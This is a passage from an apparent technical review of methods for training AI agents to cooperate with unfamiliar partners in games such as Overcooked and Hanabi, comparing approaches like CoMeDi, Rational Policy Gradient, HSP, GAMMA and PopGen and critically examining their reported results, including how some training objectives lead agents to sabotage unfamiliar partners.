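L-BRDiv was the only method in the comparison to find all four corners in this task. In a repeated game with three actions, it found all three conventions, while BRDiv and LIPO found only two. In foraging, it found five of the six possible orders in three of its four runs and four orders in the other. Its cooperators did significantly better with hand-written partners in all three tasks. In the original version of the corner task, where partners earn nothing if they go to different corners, all the methods found the four conventions, and BRDiv did slightly better than the others.

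These results support choosing partners by the responses they require, but the definition doesn't specify how large the difference between responses must be. In the earlier three-policy matrix, B is its own best response because A earns only 9 with it, so under the strict definition B belongs in the minimum coverage set. L-BRDiv would exclude B if τ were above 1. The designer also has to choose the number of partners, which is hard in a large game with an unknown number of conventions.

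### How self-sabotage gets a high score

A low cross-play return can mean that two policies have different conventions, or that one of them is sabotaging the game. Suppose policy A′ cooks exactly like A, except that it begins by putting a plate in an unusual place. A′ cooperates if its partner picks up the plate, and otherwise blocks the kitchen until time runs out. It still earns about 10 with a copy of itself, because the copy picks up the plate, but it earns 0 with A. The pair A and A′ therefore gets the same 20 as A and C, even though A′ adds no new way of cooking.

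*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* calls such a signal a handshake. Cross-play minimisation encourages handshakes because it rewards a policy for earning a lot with one partner and as little as possible with another. The easiest way to do both is to identify the partner. In Hanabi, policies trained this way play unplayable cards to end the game early when paired with an unfamiliar partner.

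Self-sabotage also makes the population hard to learn from. Rahman, Cui and Stone point out that a cooperator can earn a high return with a self-sabotaging partner only if it happens to perform the expected actions while exploring. Even then, it learns one arbitrary greeting. A policy with the same cooking convention but a different greeting would count as new under cross-play minimisation.

Even so, Rahman, Cui and Stone argue against excluding these partners altogether, because a real teammate might behave this way. L-BRDiv has no safeguard against them, though in the repeated game the researchers hid information about the partner so that handshakes could not develop. Their argument would be stronger if only a limited number of greetings were likely. In most uses, p(n) for any particular greeting is close to 0, so training with it has almost no benefit.

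### Hiding whether the partner is familiar

One remedy is to prevent policies from distinguishing self-play from cross-play. In 2023, Cui, Lupu and colleagues introduced ADVERSITY, a method for Hanabi that uses the fact that players cannot see their own cards. It takes what a player observed in cross-play and constructs an imaginary game that fits those observations but could have come from self-play. The same observations are then equally likely to come from either, so a player can no longer infer from a strange hint that sabotage will be rewarded.

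*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* describes this approach as very effective in games with hidden information, but it cannot work in Overcooked-AI, where both cooks see the whole kitchen. For example, if a plate is still on the counter, no hidden fact could change what that means.

CoMeDi, the method proposed in the same paper, handles fully visible games with a procedure called mixed play. It trains policies one at a time and keeps the earlier ones frozen. Each new policy n trains against the earlier policy m that is currently most compatible with it. A mixed-play episode works as follows:

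1. Choose a random time step at which to switch to self-play.
2. Until then, choose each cook's action at random from either n or m, and do not use these steps for training.
3. From that point on, let n play with a copy of itself and train on the rewards.

The full objective is to maximise

J(n, n) − α J(n, m) + β Jₘᵢₓ(n, m)

where Jₘᵢₓ is the return from the self-play part of mixed-play episodes. Suppose n puts its plate in the unusual place and nobody picks it up. In pure cross-play minimisation, this means that n should start blocking. In mixed play, the same situation can lead into self-play, where blocking loses reward. With a large enough β, handshakes stop being worthwhile.

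The paper tests this in Balance Beam, a game on a line with five positions. Both players move one or two places at each of two time steps and earn a point whenever they land on the same position, so a perfect score is 2. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. The first convention, trained by self-play, resembled a hand-written agent that goes right when several moves are equally good. The paper then tests whether a second policy works well with an agent that goes left instead.

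| Weight of mixed play (β) | Self-play | Cross-play with first convention | Steps off the line in cross-play | Score with left-biased agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% of games | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0 | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0 | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0 | 1.232 |

Without mixed play, the second policy had the lowest cross-play score, so it would count as the most different. But part of that difference came from walking off the line, and it did worst with the left-biased agent. At β = 1, the correction was too strong, and the second policy played perfectly with the first convention in 24% of games. An intermediate value worked best, so the designer still has to tune β.

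In the main test, 25 people played 40-second games of Overcooked with four agents. Two agents had learned from populations of eight policies trained by cross-play minimisation, one with mixed play (CoMeDi) and one without. A third had learned from eight policies trained to differ in their action probabilities, and the last had trained by self-play. In Coordination Ring, the average scores were 3.68 for CoMeDi, 2.48 for cross-play minimisation alone, 2.24 for different action probabilities, and 2.08 for self-play. CoMeDi's lead over each of the others was significant (p < .001). CoMeDi also scored slightly higher than an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 (p = .045).

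Preventing sabotage clearly mattered, since cross-play minimisation without that safeguard had only a small advantage over comparing actions. It is less clear that CoMeDi did better with people because it had learned more conventions. The CoMeDi agent was better at the task itself, which would help with almost any partner. Paired with a copy of itself, it served 5.36 dishes in this kitchen, compared with 3.47 for the self-play agent and 3.06 for the agent trained without mixed play.

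The paper also examines which of CoMeDi's eight conventions people followed. Nearly half of the situations in play could be matched to a single convention. Of the matched situations, half fit the first convention, which was the ordinary self-play policy, two others accounted for 25% and 15%, and the remaining five made up less than a tenth. When each person was assigned to the convention they followed most, 20 people fell under the first and 5 under the two others. The extra conventions were useful for some people, but people made little use of most of them.

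### Requiring each policy to suit some partner

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, argue that hiding the partner's identity does not remove the cause of self-sabotage. They use a game with only one move. One player chooses A or B, the other chooses C, D or E, and both receive the same reward:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
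| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A sensible population consists of one team that plays A and C and another that plays B and E. Each team earns 1 in self-play and 0 when they swap members, so the simple score is 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2. If the first team replaces C with D, its self-play return falls to 0.9, but one of the cross-play returns falls from 0 to −1, so the score rises to 1 + 0.9 − 0 + 1 = 2.9.

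D is a worse choice than C whether the partner plays A or B. Its only advantage is that it hurts the other team more. Making self-play and cross-play look alike cannot help, because nobody observes anything before moving, so there is no handshake to detect and no familiar situation to disguise.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore require every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. Formally, each policy a maximises its diversity objective subject to

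a ∈ BR(b) for some policy b

where BR(b) is the set of best responses to b. Action C is allowed because it is the best response to A, and E because it is the best response to B. D is a best response to nothing, even to a partner that mixes A and B at random, so the constraint excludes it.

Checking every possible partner during training would be impractical, so the Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) algorithm gives each policy a training partner called a manipulator. The policy learns only to maximise its reward with its manipulator, so it is never rewarded for doing harm. The manipulator learns how its behaviour changes what the policy will learn next, and adjusts that behaviour to make the policies in the population less compatible. For example, one manipulator may always move clockwise so that its policy learns to do the same, while another leads its policy to move anticlockwise. RPG discards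 the manipulators after training.

A policy trained only with its manipulator may behave badly with any other partner just because the situation is unfamiliar. To prevent this, RPG also trains each policy a small amount with the other members of the population, but this makes the policies more compatible with each other. Lauffer and colleagues found that reducing this training helped in finding different conventions, while increasing it made the policies more robust.

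They compared ordinary cross-play minimisation, CoMeDi and RPG in Cramped Room:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-play minimisation | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| RPG | 240 | 240 |

The simple score is misleading here. It gives RPG's population no diversity and the other two a great deal, but videos show that when the other methods' agents met an unfamiliar partner, they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner could not serve anything. Mixed play had not prevented this sabotage. The exact scores for CoMeDi, a baseline here, may not reflect the best it could do, but the behaviour in the videos does not look like a convention.

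Lauffer and colleagues conclude that Cramped Room has very little real diversity to find, but another of their experiments complicates this. They used RPG to search for a partner that would expose the weaknesses of a self-play agent in the same kitchen. The agent scored 240 with itself but only 4.6 with this partner, which moved anticlockwise while the agent expected clockwise movement. The partner's behaviour is reasonable, so incompatible conventions do exist in Cramped Room. RPG's policies may have scored 240 in cross-play partly because they had learned to adapt to each other during practice.

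RPG can also find different conventions without sabotage. In the grid game STORM, two agents collect red or green coins and earn a reward for meeting with matching colours. RPG produced one policy that prefers red and one that prefers green. When paired, they began by collecting different colours, then switched in response to the mismatch and still earned a partial reward. CoMeDi's cross-play reward fell to zero. In a version with an added square that took points from both players whenever either stood on it, CoMeDi's agents learned to use the square against unfamiliar partners, but RPG's did not.

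The best-response rule is weaker in long games than in the one-move example. A′, the cook with the plate greeting, is a best response to a copy of itself because the copy will block the kitchen unless it sees the right greeting, so the rule alone would allow A′. RPG guards against such policies better than the rule alone, since its policies never earn reward by blocking and lose reward if they block during practice with others. But Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that training ends with policies that satisfy the rule.

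RPG also takes a lot of computation. In the experiments, cross-play minimisation took about twice as long as ordinary training, and RPG took about three times as long again. RPG needs large batches of games because estimates of how a manipulator affects another agent's learning are noisy.

### Regret with the current cooperator

Cross-play minimisation compares partners with each other and ignores what the cooperator can already do. ROTATE, which Caroline Wang, Arrasy Rahman and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead looks for partners with whom the current cooperator has high regret. Regret is the difference between what the best possible response would earn with a partner and what the cooperator earns. For a partner p and a cooperator c, it is

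max over all b of J(b, p) − J(c, p)

Suppose the cooperator in the three-policy example has learned only A's convention. Its regret is 10 − 10 = 0 with A, 10 − 9 = 1 with B, and 10 − 0 = 10 with C, so C is the most useful partner to add. Once the cooperator has learned to play with C, its regret with C falls to 0 and the search moves on to other partners, but the incompatibility score for A and C remains 20 whatever the cooperator has learned.

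Regret rules out partners who ruin every game, because even the best response earns nothing with them. But it does not rule out A′, because a partner that knows the greeting earns 10 with A′ and the cooperator earns 0, which gives the maximum regret of 10. According to Lauffer and colleagues, ROTATE runs into self-sabotage and tries to prevent it by mixing situations from self-play and cross-play, much as CoMeDi does.

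In their own experiments, the researchers adapted PAIRED, an older regret-based method, to choose partners in a version of STORM where agents cannot see each other's position. PAIRED failed because of sabotage, with an average training reward of 0.13. With RPG's restriction added, it reached 0.93. The researchers then attacked several trained agents with partners chosen to maximise regret, again allowing only partners that RPG would train. The self-play agent scored 0.16, an agent from an RPG diversity population scored 0.25, and the agent trained with regret and RPG scored 0.84.

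The test favours the regret-trained agent, since it had trained against the same kind of attack. Still, the diversity population was barely more robust than self-play in the worst case, even without sabotage. The population had only two members, so the attack may have found conventions that neither of them used. Larger populations could cover more conventions. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) uses the cross-play matrix to group the members of such a population by convention before training a cooperator.

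## Partners drawn from motives, human data and written descriptions

A population of training partners can score well on measures of behavioural difference and incompatibility even if none of its members resembles a likely partner. Some researchers therefore start from a reason why real partners differ and derive the differences between policies from it. They have used partners' preferences, recordings of human play, and descriptions written by a language model.

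### Partners with their own preferences

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out that self-play populations contain only partners trained to maximise the game's reward, while people often want something else. They built a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Both soups earn 20 points and a mixture earns nothing, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner in their Fictitious Co-Play population learned to cook only onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the cooperator trained with them added onions and ruined the soup.

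Their method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), trains two agents together. One maximises the game's reward, and the other, which later serves as a training partner, maximises a private reward:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ

Here φₖ counts how often event k happens at a given step, and wₖ is a random weight. In the onion-only kitchens, the weight is −10, 0 or 10 for taking an onion, putting one in a pot, or picking up a finished soup. It is 0 or 10 for taking a dish and −10 or 0 for delivering a soup. The game's own reward is a sixth term, with a weight of 0 or 1. This gives 216 possible combinations of weights.

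A partner might have a weight of 10 for putting onions in a pot, −10 for delivering soup, and 0 for everything else. It would earn 30 for filling a pot with three onions and lose 10 for delivering the soup, so it leaves delivery to its teammate. A partner with positive weights on dishes, finished soups and the game's reward would rather serve. The extra rewards in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* guide agents towards the shared task, whereas a hidden utility can lead a partner away from it.

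Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. The proof constructs this reward from the policy itself, situation by situation, so it does not show that a reward based on a handful of weighted events can reproduce how people play. The result also does not cover people who adapt to their partner during the game.

Different weights often produce the same behaviour, so HSP trains 36 biased partners and keeps 18. It measures the variety of a set S by

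ED(S) = Σᵢ,ⱼ Σₖ cₖ |ECₖ(i) − ECₖ(j)|

where ECₖ(i) is how often event k happens in an average game with partner i, and cₖ scales the counts so that common events don't dominate. The algorithm starts with a random partner and repeatedly adds the one that raises the total most.

HSP therefore still uses a distance between policies when it selects partners, though this one ignores some trivial differences. Two chefs who carry onions to the pot by different routes have the same event counts, so the distance between them is 0. But the distance is also 0 between a clockwise and an anticlockwise cook in Coordination Ring, where direction matters a great deal. HSP fills the other half of its population with 18 MEP policies (six agents at three checkpoints each), which may supply some of the conventions that the distance misses.

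With the human proxy in Counter Circuit, a kitchen built around a central counter, the full method averaged 107. Removing the filter, so that all 36 biased partners stayed alongside the MEP policies, lowered the average to 84. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to duplicates, but the same 36 partners without any MEP policies averaged 97, so duplicates can't be the whole explanation. The larger population may have needed more training.

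### How people scored with HSP

HSP's largest advantage came with hand-written partners. In Distant Tomato, it scored 278 with a partner that only puts tomatoes in pots, while the other methods scored between 16 and 23. This partner wasn't in the training population, but HSP generates partners with this kind of fixed preference for one event.

The researchers then recruited 60 people, 12 for each of five kitchens. Over 90% had never played the game. Participants first played freely with four agents and ranked them, then tried to score as highly as possible in 24 games. The researchers slowed the agents to roughly human speed because people in earlier trials had felt they could contribute little. The table shows average rewards from the scored games, over both starting positions.

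| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | TrajeDi | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

HSP did clearly better in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit it was the only agent that could pass onions across the central counter from either side, and in Many Orders it used a middle pot that the others mostly ignored.

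In Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated the method, HSP had the lowest average score, although the differences are small compared with the variation between games. Onion soup is the better strategy there, so an agent that can also cook tomato soup gains little when people are trying to score. HSP did behave as intended, correctly adding tomatoes to a partner's tomato soup 1.4 times per game, while the other agents never did. Participants commonly called it the best partner in this kitchen. In the free-play rankings, people preferred HSP in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where MEP came first. Scores don't capture this benefit because the game gives no points for letting people cook what they like.

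### Sampling partners from a model of play

Recordings of human games can replace some of the guesswork about motives. Carroll and colleagues trained their cooperator with a single imitation model, which tends to blend its players into one. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, instead fit a model that can imitate many styles and produce new ones. Their method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder reads a recorded game and summarises a player's style as a code z of 16 numbers. The decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. In its standard form, training maximises

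E[Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, history)] − β × KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the encoder's codes, q(z | game), close to a standard normal distribution, N(0, I), so that a random code is likely to produce a sensible player. To train the cooperator, the program draws a new z for each episode and uses the decoder as the partner.

The recorded games can also come from simulated agents. Liang and colleagues paired the members of existing populations for 100,000 games and trained a model on each set of games. They argue that the model fills gaps between the original agents, and show plots in which its partners cover a wider area than the population does. This is weak evidence, since the plots reduce 16 dimensions to two. A code halfway between those of a clockwise and an anticlockwise cook might also produce a cook who keeps changing direction.

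There are far fewer human games, with 15 in Counter Circuit and 38 shorter ones in Multi-strategy Counter, a new version of that kitchen with onions and tomatoes. So Liang and colleagues first train the model on simulated play, then adjust it using the human games. They also encode the human games and average the codes to get z̄. The cooperator then trains with partners drawn from N(z̄, I) instead of N(0, I), which makes human-like styles more common.

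Shifting the centre works best if people's styles form one cluster. Suppose one number in the code represents direction, with half of the people at −2 (clockwise) and half at +2 (anticlockwise). Their average is 0, so the shift changes nothing, and only about 5% of draws are −2 or lower, or +2 or higher.

Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people recruited online. The table gives average scores in 60-second games. The first three rows compare training directly with a population to training with a generative model of that population.

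| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generative model | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games only | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP plus human games, steered | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

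With simulated populations, the generative model helped significantly in every case except MEP in Counter Circuit (p = .64). With human games alone, it helped in only one of the two kitchens.

The steered agent scored highest in both kitchens. The researchers claim it beat the most competitive baselines by 60% and 43%, but its lead over the best direct method was smaller. By their scores, it did 20% better than MEP in Counter Circuit and 9% better than the agent trained with imitated humans in Multi-strategy Counter. The 9% difference isn't significant (p = .43).

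Steering with human data added 10 points in Counter Circuit and about 5 in Multi-strategy Counter, compared with training on a generative model of MEP alone. The standard errors are around 2 to 3 points per agent, so the second gain could easily be chance. In Multi-strategy Counter, most of the improvement over ordinary MEP came without any human games.

Strouse and colleagues found that Fictitious Co-Play does better than training with imitated humans, but here the imitation-trained agent scored more than twice as high in both kitchens. The comparison may understate how well Fictitious Co-Play performs, because its population had only 8 seeds, compared with 32 in the original study.

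A generative model can't compensate for strategies missing from its data. In Multi-strategy Counter, the CoMeDi population never used tomatoes, so neither did the partners modelled on it, and the cooperators trained with each group did badly with people. Liang and colleagues suggest that CoMeDi didn't include both kinds of cook because combining onion and tomato strategies can leave the kitchen in an unrecoverable state.

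Having too few human games can also hurt performance. In an earlier round of the study, adjusting the whole model to human play gave a score of 34 in Multi-strategy Counter, while adjusting only the decoder gave 104. The researchers think the full model overfitted to the few games available. In later tests, a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model largely fixed the problem.

### Turning descriptions into partners

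In *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a description of the game and writes different ways for partners to play it, such as being a cook who specialises in taking onions to the pot. It writes more of these than are needed, gives each an estimated probability, and then selects and merges the best ones.

To measure variety, the researchers convert each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, scaled to length 1. The diversity of K descriptions is the average distance between their embeddings:

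D = [2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ √(2(1 − eₖ · eₗ)), summed over all pairs k < l

Identical embeddings have a dot product eₖ · eₗ of 1 and a distance of 0. A dot product of 0.75 gives a distance of about 0.71, and a dot product of 0 gives about 1.41. For 30 descriptions, PopGen produced an average distance of 0.73, compared with 0.45 when each description was requested separately. The separate descriptions scored higher for quality (14.5 out of 15, compared with 12.7), but the scores came from another language model, which judged realism, relevance and detail.

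A second stage turns each description into a short Python program that chooses actions. The program plays several games with a fixed partner, and a model that can read images checks whether each game matches the description. If too few games match, another model explains what went wrong and the language model rewrites the program, for up to five attempts. PopGen keeps the version with the highest share of matching games. When tested from starting positions not used during rewriting, the first versions matched in 57% of games on average and the final versions in 66%.

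SemDiv, an earlier method, also starts with descriptions but has the language model write a reward function for each and trains an agent on it. When Teiletche and colleagues tried this with PopGen's descriptions, the agents' behaviour matched the description in only 43% of games. In a foraging game the share was 13%, compared with 61% for programs. Hidden-utility methods could have the same problem, because an agent can maximise a reward meant to express a preference without showing the intended behaviour.

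### PopGen with scripted strangers

Teiletche and colleagues tested cooperators in four games:

- In Point-Mass Rendezvous, two agents earn 2 points for meeting at the same one of four landmarks.
- In Level-Based Foraging, agents collect food, some of which is too heavy for one agent.
- In Predator-Prey, an agent can catch a rabbit alone for 0.5 points, or two can catch a stag together for 2.
- In Overcooked, two cooks share a large kitchen and earn rewards for subtasks as well as for finished soups.

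Each game had four held-out partners, written by hand and hidden from the language models. In Predator-Prey, for instance, one partner hunts only stags and another only rabbits. The next table compares PopGen with whichever of four other methods (self-play populations, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and CoMeDi) scored best in each cell. It gives means and standard deviations over five runs. The worst case is each run's lowest score with any of the held-out partners.

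| Game | PopGen, average | Best other, average | PopGen, worst case | Best other, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Mass Rendezvous | 1.70 ± 0.56 | 1.56 ± 0.39 | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 1.40 ± 0.52 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.73 ± 0.08 |
| Predator-Prey | 1.59 ± 0.08 | 1.30 ± 0.17 | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 1.07 ± 0.14 |
| Overcooked | 120.9 ± 59.3 | 86.3 ± 31.5 | 31.2 ± 44.6 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |

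PopGen has the highest mean in every column, but only its lead in Predator-Prey is large compared with the variation between runs. In Overcooked, its mean worst-case score is almost three times CoMeDi's 11.2, but the 95% confidence interval for PopGen's mean, about −24 to 87, easily includes CoMeDi's score.

Scores can't fall below zero here, so a standard deviation larger than the mean means the results varied widely between runs. Worst-case scores of 111, 12, 11, 11 and 11 would produce the reported figures, and so would 96, 60, 0, 0 and 0. In the first case, PopGen typically does about as well as CoMeDi. In the second, most runs fail completely with at least one partner. Whatever the actual scores were, at least one run must have scored about 82 or more with its worst partner. PopGen can therefore produce a cooperator that copes with all four unfamiliar partners, but five runs are too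 few to tell how often it does.

Scores with each partner in Overcooked give more detail:

| Held-out partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | Self-play population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only puts onions in pots | 36 | 11 | 12 |
| Puts onions in pots and starts cooking | 341 | 81 | 242 |
| Fetches dishes and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 |
| Waits by the pot and serves | 53 | 112 | 0 |

CoMeDi did better with the two partners that serve, because its cooperator mostly loads pots. Its worst-case score was a steady 11.2, with a partner that also only loads pots. The cooperator trained with a self-play population got 12 with the same partner without serving a single soup, so those points came from the partner's own work. CoMeDi's similar score therefore reflects a consistent failure to work with this partner.

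The other methods' populations were also poor. When the 20 self-play agents in the Overcooked population played with copies of themselves, serving made up about 0% of their subtasks. These agents had trained for far less time than the partners in Strouse and colleagues' study, and most methods had only four partners. Outperforming cooperators trained on such populations is modest evidence that descriptions are a better source of variety.

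Teiletche and colleagues studied population size by giving each cooperator eight partners and varying how many were distinct, from one to eight. With one or two distinct behaviours, every cooperator failed with at least one held-out partner. With three or more, the average worst-case score rose to as much as 39. Adding a fourth distinct behaviour raised the average reward by 34%, and the gains levelled off after that.

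Embedding diversity also levelled off after four behaviours, which the researchers take to mean that the first few already cover most of the game. However, their measure includes the duplicates. If every pair of distinct descriptions were equally far apart, a pool made from two behaviours would have 57% of the maximum diversity and one made from four would have 86%, so diversity would level off even if each new behaviour were as different as the last. The levelling of rewards is better evidence, though the held-out partners cover only a few ways of dividing the work.

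### What each source can miss

HSP can vary only what its designer has listed as an event. The lists Yu and colleagues used would leave out hesitation, a preferred direction around the counter, and a habit of copying one's partner. Random weights can also create motives that hardly anyone has. In the kitchens with tomatoes, some partners earn 10 points each time they add an ingredient that makes a soup worthless. A beginner might do this by mistake, but few people would do it as often as they could.

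Recordings of human play capture habits that nobody thought to list, including hesitation and mistakes. But 15 games may not include a rare style. Those games also pair people with each other, and people may behave differently with a program. Liang and colleagues found that people's scores rose during the study, so a model of beginners may soon be out of date.

A language model can suggest ways of playing that appear in no recording, and it does not need a list of events. But it probably favours roles that are easy to name, such as "server", over habits that are hard to put into words. Embeddings may also underrate small but decisive differences, since "walks clockwise" and "walks anticlockwise" are nearly the same sentence. Unlike the other two methods, PopGen has not been tested with people, so it is unclear whether behaviour that a language model rates as realistic resembles what people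 do.

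## Training one agent to adapt to many partners

A cooperative agent benefits from varied training partners only if it learns to tell them apart during play and adapt to each one. An agent that behaves the same way with every partner can at best learn a compromise strategy.

### Ten rounds of the lever game

Suppose an agent and its partner play the lever game for ten rounds, and after each round both see which lever the other pulled. The partner always pulls the same one of the nine 1.0 levers. Unlike in the one-shot game, the agent can learn from the partner's earlier choices.

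An agent that also sticks to one 1.0 lever has a 1/9 chance of matching the partner in all ten rounds and otherwise never matches, so its expected total score is 10 × 1/9, or about 1.11. An agent that copies the partner's last lever has the same 1/9 chance of matching in the first round but always matches in the nine rounds after that, so its expected total is 9 + 1/9, or about 9.11.

Copying fails if the partner also copies. If one agent starts on lever 4 and the other on lever 7, they swap levers every round and never match. They match only if they start on the same lever, so the pair's expected score is only 10/9.

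An agent can solve this by randomizing: after each mismatch, it copies its partner's last choice with probability ½ and otherwise repeats its own lever. Two such agents match as soon as exactly one of them switches, which happens with probability ½ in each round.

| Agent | Expected score with a fixed partner | Expected score with another agent of its own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Always pulls the same lever | 1.11 | 1.11 |
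| Copies the partner's last lever | 9.11 | 1.11 |
| Copies with probability ½ | 8.22 | 8.22 |

If all the training partners are fixed, training favours the agent that always copies, because 9.11 is better than 8.22. Making the fixed partners more varied doesn't change this, because the cooperator would still never meet a partner that adapts to it.

### Inferring the partner from history

In principle, a cooperator can identify its partner with Bayes' rule. After it has seen the partner's actions a₁, …, aₜ in situations s₁, …, sₜ, the probability that it is playing with partner i is

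P(i | history) ∝ P(i) × πᵢ(a₁ | s₁) × … × πᵢ(aₜ | sₜ)

Suppose one cook fetches onions 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and an agent's partner is equally likely to be either. If the partner fetches onions on its first two trips, the probability that it is the first cook is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%.

Most cooperators approximate this with a recurrent network. At each step, the network combines the new observation with numbers it stored at earlier steps and uses the result to choose an action. Training rewards only the return, so the network learns to store clues about the partner only if they help increase the return. Sriraman and colleagues encourage the network to store such clues by also training it to predict which member of the population the partner is.

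Training one agent to adapt to many partners can work very well in a simple game. Sriraman and colleagues used a 20-round lever game with eight levers of equal value, in which each agent sees its partner's last three choices. Copying a fixed partner perfectly would earn an average of 19 + 1/8 points out of 20, or 95.6%. Their Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 95.2% with fixed partners, so it had evidently learned to copy them.

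Adapting is harder to learn when its benefits take longer to appear. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a signalling game with 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob either guesses the number, scoring +1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or passes and scores 0. He then learns the true number. Alice agents from different training runs use different codes.

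If each code has a separate signal for every number, a Bob that passes until he can work out a signal's meaning averages about 13 points, while a Bob that always passes scores 0. But a random guess loses half a point on average, so until Bob has learned to remember the code, passing is better than guessing. Ni and colleagues found that a single best response had more trouble adapting as the number of training partners grew, and that it settled into one general policy for every partner.

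### Sampling difficult partners more often

A cooperator that maximises its average return may also neglect the partners it finds difficult, because it can earn more by getting even better with the easy ones. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* counters this by drawing difficult partners more often. MEP ranks the n partners from 1, for the one with whom the cooperator scores highest, to n, for the one with whom it scores lowest. It then draws partner i with probability

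rankᵢ^β / Σⱼ rankⱼ^β

At β = 0, every partner is equally likely. With five partners and β = 1, the hardest partner appears in 33% of games and the easiest in 7%. With β = 3, the shares are 56% and 0.4%. As β increases, training comes closer to maximising the cooperator's score with its worst partner in the population. Cooperators trained with β = 0 did worse with the human proxy.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the cooperator's lowest score with any partner in the population limits how badly it can do with a person, provided that one of those partners plays almost exactly like that person. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the population covers human play.

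A cooperator can score low with a partner even when it has nothing more to learn from that partner. MEP's population includes untrained checkpoints, and in Forced Coordination even a perfect cooperator can achieve little with a partner that acts at random. Such a partner keeps a high rank however well the cooperator plays. Choosing partners by regret, as ROTATE does, avoids this problem.

### Preparing for an unreliable partner

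Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, seek robustness without a population. They argue that good populations require a lot of task-specific design and become too expensive for large problems such as training language models. In their method, agents train together, and each prepares for a partner whose behaviour an imaginary adversary has made somewhat worse. An agent with strategy x and a partner with strategy y maximises

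min over p of [U(x, p) + (1/τ) × KL(p, y)]

Here U is the agent's expected payoff and p is the altered version of the partner's strategy. The KL term penalises the adversary for large alterations. If τ is close to 0, the adversary can change almost nothing, so the agent maximises its ordinary average payoff. As τ grows, the objective approaches the worst case.

For example, suppose a partner brings a plate 90% of the time. An agent that relies on the partner earns 10 when the plate arrives and 0 when it doesn't, while an agent that fetches its own plate always earns 8. Relying on the partner is worth 9.0 on average, 8.4 at τ = 0.1, 7.5 at τ = 0.2 and 0 in the worst case. The agent therefore switches to fetching its own plate at some τ between 0.1 and 0.2.

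The adversary can only change how often the partner takes actions it already sometimes takes, because any other change makes the KL term infinite. Qu and colleagues add a bonus for randomness, which keeps every action possible. But if the partner in the lever game nearly always pulls lever 4, a mildly risk-averse agent still does best by pulling lever 4. The method prepares an agent for a partner that is less reliable than expected, which is a different problem from meeting a partner that follows another convention.

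It also discourages free-riding, in which one agent leaves the work to the other. Qu and colleagues illustrate this with two robots that push an object towards a target at distance d. Both lose reward if the object misses the target, and each loses reward for its own effort. With ordinary objectives, each pushes with an average force of d/3, so the object falls short. With risk aversion τ and a randomness bonus of weight ε, each pushes harder, with an average force of d/(3 − τε).

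At τε = 0.5, the force is 0.4d, which gives both robots the best possible payoff. At τε = 1, they reach the target on average but spend so much effort that they are worse off than without risk aversion. A separate theorem shows that, in two-player games with a finite number of actions, the largest possible difference between the players' effort costs shrinks at least as fast as 1/√τ.

Both results assume that each player's effort reduces that player's own reward, whereas the standard games in this field have only a shared reward. Qu and colleagues report that their training algorithm coordinated more reliably with unfamiliar partners than IPPO, a standard method in which each agent learns separately. That comparison doesn't show whether risk aversion would work better than training with a well-made population of partners.

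### One response for each group of partners

Ni and colleagues split the cooperator into several specialists. Their method, TBS, first measures the similarity of two training partners, A and B, by

[J(A, B) + J(B, A)] / [J(A, A) + J(B, B)]

For policies A and B in the earlier three-policy example, this ratio is (9 + 9)/(10 + 10) = 0.9, and for A and C it is 0. TBS groups similar partners and trains one best response for each group. Cross-play minimisation uses the same kind of returns to create partners, while TBS uses them to organise existing ones.

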